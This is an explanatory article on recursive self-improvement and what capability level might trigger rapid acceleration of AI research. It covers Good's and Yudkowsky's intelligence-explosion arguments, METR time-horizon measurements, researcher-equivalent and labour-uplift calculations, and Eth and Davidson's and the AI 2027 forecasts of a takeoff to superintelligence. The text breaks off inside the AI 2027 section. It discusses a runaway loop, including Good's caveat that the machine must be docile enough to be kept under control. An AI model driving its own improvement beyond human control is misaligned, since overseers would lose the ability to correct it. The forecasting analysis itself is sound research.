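# Recursive self-improvement as a takeoff threshold: what capability level would set off rapid acceleration of AI research

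## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then even better at building AI. Writers use the term whether people direct every step, set only the goals, or have no part in the process. A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before because AI is doing the research. RSI does not necessarily lead to a takeoff, and most of the dispute is about when it would.

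The idea that AI could speed up AI research was speculative for decades, until AI companies began handing part of their own engineering to their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code (code accepted into the company's shared code base). Salvaggio (2026) reports that figure sceptically in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He also notes that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has since attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI help, though "with substantial uncertainty".

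### How a frontier model gets built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Work on one starts when a researcher suspects that a different network design or mix of training text would give a better model. Engineers code the idea and test it, typically in small training runs that compare the new method with the old one at a fraction of the cost of a full run. Many ideas fail at this stage. Those that work go into a large training run, which adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well.

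The model then goes through more training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Salvaggio says accounts for many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. In this method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. Finally, the company tests what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, and uses the results to help decide what to try next.

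AI now helps most with code, which in turn helps with experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure showing that the share of the company's research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Choosing which ideas to test is harder to hand over to AI. Salvaggio reports that when researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers, the agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

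### Researchers, compute and data

Researchers are the first input to AI research. Leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled their total staff each year, according to estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

Computing power, or compute, has three uses in AI development: training compute trains the final model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including those that now help with research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, while 90% went to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a released product. So an AI system that produces thousands of good ideas still needs chips to find out which ones work.

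The remaining input is data, meaning the text a model learns from and, increasingly, the practice problems and expert answers that companies build or buy for the later stages of training.

Better methods let a company get more out of the same inputs. The usual measure of this is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

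Estimates for modern models vary a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the large text-prediction run. Two others cover the whole training process and put the yearly gain at 3.5 times and 10 times. Over three years, those two rates compound to a 43-fold gain and a thousandfold gain, so there is a lot of uncertainty about the quantity that AI help is supposed to raise.

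In the simplest models of AI progress, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so tripling either has the same effect. These models leave out how the two interact. There is evidence that newer methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and some may help only if compute keeps growing.

### The loop

With those pieces in place the loop is short:

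better AI → more research done → higher algorithmic efficiency → better AI

In what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, human researchers and AI systems together improve algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and training compute determine how capable the next model is, and that model then joins the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a one-unit gain in the capabilities of today's models adds to the capabilities of the next generation.

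The answer depends on every link, because the strengths of the links multiply. Suppose a new model doubles the amount of code a team can write, but the team's experiments were already waiting for chips, so the team finds only 20% more improvements. Only that 20% gain carries through to the rest of the loop.

Two other feedback loops operate alongside the core one. First, past discoveries affect how hard the next discovery is, as in any science, and often make it harder. Second, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the revenue loop to work more slowly than the core one, but it is clearly already operating.

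### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing guessed in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon surpass human abilities. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism of recursive self-improvement to a 1959 text by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on early computers.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with a baby's, and then, for a little more money, one with the baby Newton's. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to advance far faster after that than ever before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling,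 but thought it probably did not.

The most widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

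Good set the threshold at a machine better than every human at every intellectual task, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A machine that beat every human engineer at designing AI would be enough, even if it were bad at everything else. The weak point is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine can design a better one, how much better the new machine would be and how long the design would take are still open questions.

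The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear but think it plausible that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined it, citing his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The phrase certainly appears a year later in the abstract of his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), among the advantages that artificial minds might have over evolved ones. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own workings. In December 2008 he wrote an essay on the idea, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, he argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or go "FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace was unbelievably unlikely.

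AI companies now use their models to help people build the next ones, as with Claude, and progress has sped up without exploding. This does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim was about a system working entirely on improving itself. But it does mean that there is a middle ground, at least for a while, in which people and AI systems improve AI together.

### Four claims under one name

Since people attach "RSI" to anything from a helpful coding tool to a runaway superintelligence, Cunningham and colleagues mostly set the term aside and define narrower ones. Their definitions yield four claims:

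1. A feedback loop exists. What AI systems produce today goes back in as an input to the AI systems of tomorrow.
2. AI could do all of AI research. It can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost.
3. Acceleration sustains itself. AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input.
4. Capabilities explode. They go to infinity in finite time.

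The strict mathematical definition of an explosion requires growth to infinity, which nothing physical reaches. In ordinary use, an intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that takes AI capabilities far beyond the human level in a short time.

Engineers use computers to design computers, and AI has long had similar feedback loops, so we can infer little from a loop's existence about how much of the work a machine could take over. Good himself expected a long stage in which people and machines would do their best work together, with the machine handling routine calculation and the person supplying imagination. A company where AI writes nearly all the code and people decide what is worth writing has a feedback loop, possibly a strong one, but it may still be far from full automation if deciding is the hard part.

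Even if AI gets that far, and regulation or slow adoption doesn't lead companies to keep people in the work, acceleration would not necessarily follow. Good thought it unquestionably would, but J. S. Hall shows that logic alone doesn't guarantee it. If human intelligence can, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to a human one, that mind could build another equal to itself, but this doesn't imply that either can improve without limit.

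Whether AI research takes off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He introduces it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, while warning that he does not mean to argue by analogy. That reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. While *k* was below one, the neutron count rose after each adjustment of the control rod and then levelled off, but once *k* passed one, the count kept climbing.

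Yudkowsky leans towards the explosive case, but he also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which *k* stays below one. This could happen if an amount of work *w* spent on self-improvement returned only the logarithm of *w*. With base-ten logarithms, 100 units of work would return 2. Reinvesting those 2 units would bring the total to 102 and the return to 2.0086, and the next round would change only the fifth decimal place. An AI system with such returns might do every researcher's job as well as the researcher, and the self-improvement loop would still fade. The loop could also fade for lack of chips, if experiments could not keep up with the automated researchers' ideas.

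Acceleration does not require full automation either. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it depends on the feedback loops reaching a minimum strength, and a strong enough loop could in principle meet that condition while people still do part of the work.

Doubling times illustrate the difference between self-sustaining acceleration and an explosion. If capabilities double in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. That is an explosion in the strict sense. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then 9, then 7.5, then 6.75, approaching 6 but never falling below it, progress keeps accelerating forever, but capabilities are still finite at any given time.

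Acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model-building until little is left to improve there. If the low-level code that drives the chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. Similarly, if two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, and further gains depend on the other process. A spurt may also stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, but much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

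A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. The Chicago reaction had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* and no reliance on the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. (The reaction grew at a steady rate, so it would not count as accelerating on the definition above.) An AI system that can improve itself by rewriting software completes each cycle much faster than one that first needs a new chip factory.

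Today's loop could therefore strengthen for years without becoming a takeoff, or become one before AI can do everything a researcher does. How capable must AI systems be at AI research before rapid acceleration begins, and is there a single level that triggers it? Could a scaling wall prevent it? A scaling wall is a sudden end to, or sharp fall in, either the gains from adding compute or data or the growth of compute and data themselves. It might arrive before AI systems are good enough to drive the research, or afterwards, leaving them without enough resources to continue.

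## How a threshold is expressed in task length, researcher equivalents and speed

Forecasters express the threshold as the length of task that AI can finish, the number of researchers its work is worth, or how much it speeds up research. Converting between these units requires assumptions, which can affect the result more than the measurements do.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

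METR starts from self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It pays experienced professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, including most of the longest tasks, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula equivalent to

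p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be large. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. A slope of about 0.6 produces a gap of that size.

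Which success rate matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If an automatic test catches bad code within seconds, a model that fails half the time can still save a researcher work. A wrong analysis that nobody notices could mislead a team for weeks. METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimates that some work needs a success rate above 98% before automation is worthwhile. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

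A model can succeed every time at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons are hard to extrapolate to long projects. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is closer to a tenth. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes this inference, because the same success curve can arise if the rate is constant within each task but some tasks are much harder than others.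 So nobody can tell from a time horizon whether an agent that has got through the first day of a project is likely to get through the second.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

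The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 was already shaky. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. In another check, METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, and the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks.

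The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The published error bars leave out this noise and are still wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

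Analysts disagree about whether METR's published 80% horizons are too low or too high. METR found that other reasonable curves could give horizons up to twice as long for recent models. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that the published horizons are roughly ten times too long, because METR's curve ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Anyone who sets a threshold at 80% success should therefore say whether they mean a typical task of that length or one picked at random.

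*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a new round of METR measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. Faisal's account is second-hand, and the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If those estimates are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours could take a person 10 hours, or a month.

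### Task lengths proposed as triggers

These lengths are in working time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's trend, counts a workday as 8 hours, a week as 40, a month as 167 and a year as 2,000.

OpenAI's "research intern" milestone is at the short end, with tasks that take a few days. A month is the most popular marker. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would handle many month-long software tasks within five years, and many readers took this as a date for AI that could replace most remote workers. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* rejects that reading. The essay *METR Time Horizons* suggests that a horizon of about six months would probably let AI companies double the pace of their internal research and development, and that capability growth would then start to accelerate. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting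 group, cut the horizon it requires for an "automated coder" from three years to one.

On a steady exponential trend, these differences shrink when converted to dates. Going from a month to a year takes 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at the doubling time of about four months that Newsroom America gives. The cut from three years to one brings the date forward by only about six months. The shape of the trend matters more. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, exponential and faster-than-exponential curves fit the existing data equally well but imply quite different dates for very long horizons. METR notes that in AI Futures' model, a single parameter for how sharply growth in the horizon will speed up can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

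The meaning of a year-long horizon is also unclear. Most months-long human projects involve collaboration, but METR's original tasks do not. Those tasks don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. On its 16-point "messiness" scale, the tasks in its two main sets averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The people whose times METR uses also start each task without prior context, like a new contractor, so they need longer than a researcher who already knows the project. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

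In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research is growing. He writes that the task horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Extending the chart may not help much. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), going beyond tasks of about 30 hours looks difficult, and human time may not be the best measure of difficulty outside software.

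### Counting AI work in researchers

Researcher equivalents measure AI work by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much to research. To calculate this number, forecasters start with inference compute and estimate how much research work each unit yields.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for running research agents, and each chip does in one hour what would take a researcher two hours. The chips run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a researcher works 2,000, so each chip supplies nearly 9 researcher equivalents and the company has about 88,000. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, the same chips supply twice as many.

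A problem with measuring a threshold in researcher equivalents is that it treats research as one uniform quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that in the standard economic model of research, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak model would match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If no student can see which idea is worth testing, hiring more students may not help.

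His own model divides AI research into many tasks and lets AI progress feed back through two channels:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much research work a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks.

The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra work on one task can't compensate for another at all, and higher values make compensation easier. Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed the human-only level multiplied by

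1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies run. If it can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is over 360-fold. A threshold in researcher equivalents therefore means little unless it also specifies the share of tasks the AI can do.

For acceleration to sustain itself with fixed compute and a fixed human workforce, both channels must improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas:

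- Efficiency must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles.
- The ceiling set by the human-only tasks must also more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. When only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. In this model, meeting both conditions also produces an explosion in the strict sense.

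These thresholds are conditions on rates of improvement, so no particular level of capability triggers the acceleration. The share of tasks that AI can do never quite reaches 100%.

Tadepalli estimates the capability channel by converting METR's time horizon into a share of tasks. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and fits a distribution to the lengths of 96 METR tasks with measured human times. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This figure varies from 30% to 73% across his range for the distribution. The conversion is useful for relating the units, but it is shaky because benchmark task lengths depend on what the benchmark's makers chose to build and may not match how researchers spend their hours.

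Some of the growth in horizons came from extra training compute, so he credits only 46% of that growth to better software. The ceiling then doubles 3.45 times per doubling of research effort, well above the one doubling required. Efficiency doubles only 1.07 times. Over the periods he uses, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so a slightly lower estimate of efficiency growth would put it below the required one doubling.

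When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, the capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49% of draws. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. In another 37% of draws, only the capability condition held, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Existing estimates also disagree most about efficiency, by roughly a factor of ten.

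The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop. It also treats any improvement on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, including better judgement about which research directions to pursue. This assumes that enough mediocre attempts at a single task can equal an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole, but it seems doubtful for choosing a research direction.

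### From faster tasks to faster progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done, before counting limits on compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as one where the company would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. That is worth more than quadrupling the staff, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

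A progress multiplier is the factor by which AI help speeds up AI progress, either algorithmic progress alone or all progress. It is usually much smaller than the speed-up on any one task. Suppose coding takes 60% of research time and AI makes it 10 times faster. In ten hours of research, the six hours of coding would shrink to 36 minutes, and the other four hours would stay the same. The work would take 4.6 hours in total, so research would run about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the other four hours would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

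Suppose that better algorithms supply half of all AI progress and growth in compute supplies the other half. If algorithmic progress also runs 2.2 times as fast, total progress runs 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5, or about 1.6, times as fast. The tenfold gain in coding therefore makes AI progress about 60% faster.

This calculation holds the mix of work fixed: each project needs as much code as before. In practice, researchers may write more code when it gets cheap and use it in place of other work. Kwa (2026), in the METR note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, gives a general formula that allows for this. If coding took a share b of research time and is now g times faster, then

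labour uplift = (b × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − b)^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to zero recovers the fixed mix. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes g^b.

The step from researchers to algorithms is also generous, because it assumes that experiments keep up. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is roughly labour uplift to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 2.2 then speeds up research by only about 1.5. Applying both formulas to the same illustration gives:

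| Substitution between code and other work (σ) | Labour uplift | Total progress if experiments keep up | Total progress if experimental compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

So the same tenfold speed-up in coding could mean anything from 1.3 to 2.5 times faster progress.

### Why eight times the code may mean little more than twice the research

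Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (σ) is one, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

The uplift barely depends on σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers move their freed time elsewhere, so eightfold output implies that coding became 23 times faster and now takes only 17% of their time, for an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they spend 83% of their time coding, and a speed-up of 4.8 explains the same output, for an uplift of 2.91. These effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

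The estimate falls if the extra code is worth less than the old code. Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 when AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a figure he calls "sketchy", the range drops to 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

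Measuring time saved on individual tasks has the same problem. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had an AI model estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven METR staff ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these estimates as an upper bound on productivity gains.

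Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. The gap between labour uplift and progress can be even larger. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while its benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

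### Choosing a unit

Time horizons are best for judging whether a model could do a particular piece of a researcher's work, and outsiders can measure them without a company's records. Researcher equivalents are better for estimating what happens when a company runs more copies of a model or runs them more cheaply, as long as the count is given with the share of tasks those copies can do. A company deciding whether AI can make up for a staff shortage needs to measure labour uplift.

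The progress multiplier indicates whether a takeoff has begun, but a high multiplier doesn't make acceleration self-sustaining. If AI help doubles the pace of progress and the multiplier then stays at two, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on rates of improvement like those in Tadepalli's two conditions.

A threshold that combines units needs evidence for the conversion between them. Under Greenblatt's rule, the proposal that a six-month horizon would double research speed implies that such a horizon gives researchers an uplift of about 3.5. METR explains that testing this would require recording how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks of many lengths and models with different horizons.

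## The view that full automation of AI research is the trigger

People who hold this view put the threshold at full automation of AI research, at no greater cost than human researchers, because any work left to people limits the pace. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's AI research instantly and people do the remaining 5%. Research then runs 20 times as fast as before, and the company can speed it up further only by finding more people for the last 5%. Once AI can do that part too, no step has to wait for a person, and the company can expand its research workforce by adding chips or learning to run its models more cheaply.

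Eth and Davidson (2025) make this case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Their threshold is AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They assume the company gets no new chips from then on, so further progress must come from software, meaning better model designs, training methods, data and tools. If progress would accelerate even without new chips, the slow pace of building chip factories can't be relied on to prevent it.

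### How many copies a developer could run

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that these chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

A rough calculation shows where a number of that size comes from. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion words over 100 days. Its chips then process about 1.2 million words a second. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per word as training it, because training also involves working out how to adjust the model. If the chips are equally efficient at both jobs, they could produce about 3.5 million words a second, enough for 350,000 copies at 10 words a second each. The model's size doesn't affect this result directly, because a bigger model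 takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. But companies have tended to train bigger models on more text. A company that trained on 100 trillion words in the same 100 days would have enough chips to run 3.5 million copies.

Eth and Davidson expect the number of AI copies a company can run to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, the company would have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide research AI software, most of whom don't work on the most advanced models.

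Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) get a similar number by a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They assume that the leading company has compute equal to 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and uses 5% of it to run AI researchers. That would be enough to run 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At Eth and Davidson's slower pace of ten words a second, the same compute would run roughly 6 million copies.

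These numbers mean little until we know how much thinking an AI needs to match a person. Eth and Davidson consider a case where an AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, the 350,000 copies in the example above would do the work of 350 experts, a modest addition to a large company's staff. The definition of full automation therefore has to include cost.

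Eth and Davidson expect this shortfall to be brief, because better software would keep making the copies cheaper. They also point out that AI won't reach expert level at every task at once. By the time it matches people at the hardest research tasks, it should be far better than them at many others. Before then, people can concentrate on whatever AI does worst. With 95% of tasks automated, the last 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as today. So Eth and Davidson expect AI progress to speed up considerably on the way to full automation.

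### From more copies to faster progress

In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guessed that the extra researchers from full automation could shorten this to a month or two. That would be a large one-off speed-up, but whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas got harder to find.

They illustrate this with a toy model in which AI researchers write "papers". At first there is one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers. Two AI researchers can write those in a month and a half. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, it takes three-quarters as long:

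2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, which is an explosion in the mathematical sense. But if each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. The dividing line is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time. This corresponds to returns to research of r = 1, and Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests that r is above 1.

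The toy model also shows why it matters that no task is left for people. A discovery that halves the cost of running an AI researcher lets the company run twice as many, but no discovery about algorithms doubles the number of people available for tasks that still need them.

Software could improve quickly for about a year even if progress then fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined, but it would come when AI systems could already do all AI research. In their account, full automation brings fast progress in either case, and r determines whether the acceleration sustains itself.

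They consider whether the process could be held back by a shortage of chips for experiments or by the months it takes to train each new model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a bigger model. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it.

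Davidson and Houlden have since modelled how large such an explosion would be. Before they published, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson projected a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. He equated three years of progress with a roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold gain in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). In his 2023 report, he had estimated a 65% chance of a self-sustaining software acceleration after full automation, with a median gain of 100- to 1,000-fold if it happened. These gains are large but well short of the runaway growth in the toy model.

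### The AI 2027 milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. They give each a progress multiplier, which here covers only algorithmic progress, with compute staying about the same. They also estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
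|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, also faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
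| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

To qualify as a superhuman coder, an AI system must let the company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same standard for all research tasks. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher must be twice that person's lead over the median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale.

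For the coder's multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster and guess what a company could do with that:

- It could put all its chips behind one project at a time, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- It could redesign projects to use smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less compute by catching bugs beforehand and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
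- It could run more elaborate experiments that test more at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They subtract up to 20% because copies of the same model share blind spots. The guesses multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

The same kind of breakdown gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and turned to surveys. They estimate that if a company's researchers all worked 30 times as fast, having a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so progress would speed up about 7-fold. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. The loss of diversity roughly halves the result, leaving a multiplier of 26.

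Kokotajlo and Lifland checked this against interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Asked to imagine 30 copies of every colleague working at 30 times the speed, the interviewees expected overall AI progress to be about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that figure to estimate algorithmic progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for the quality of the researchers, which gave 24.

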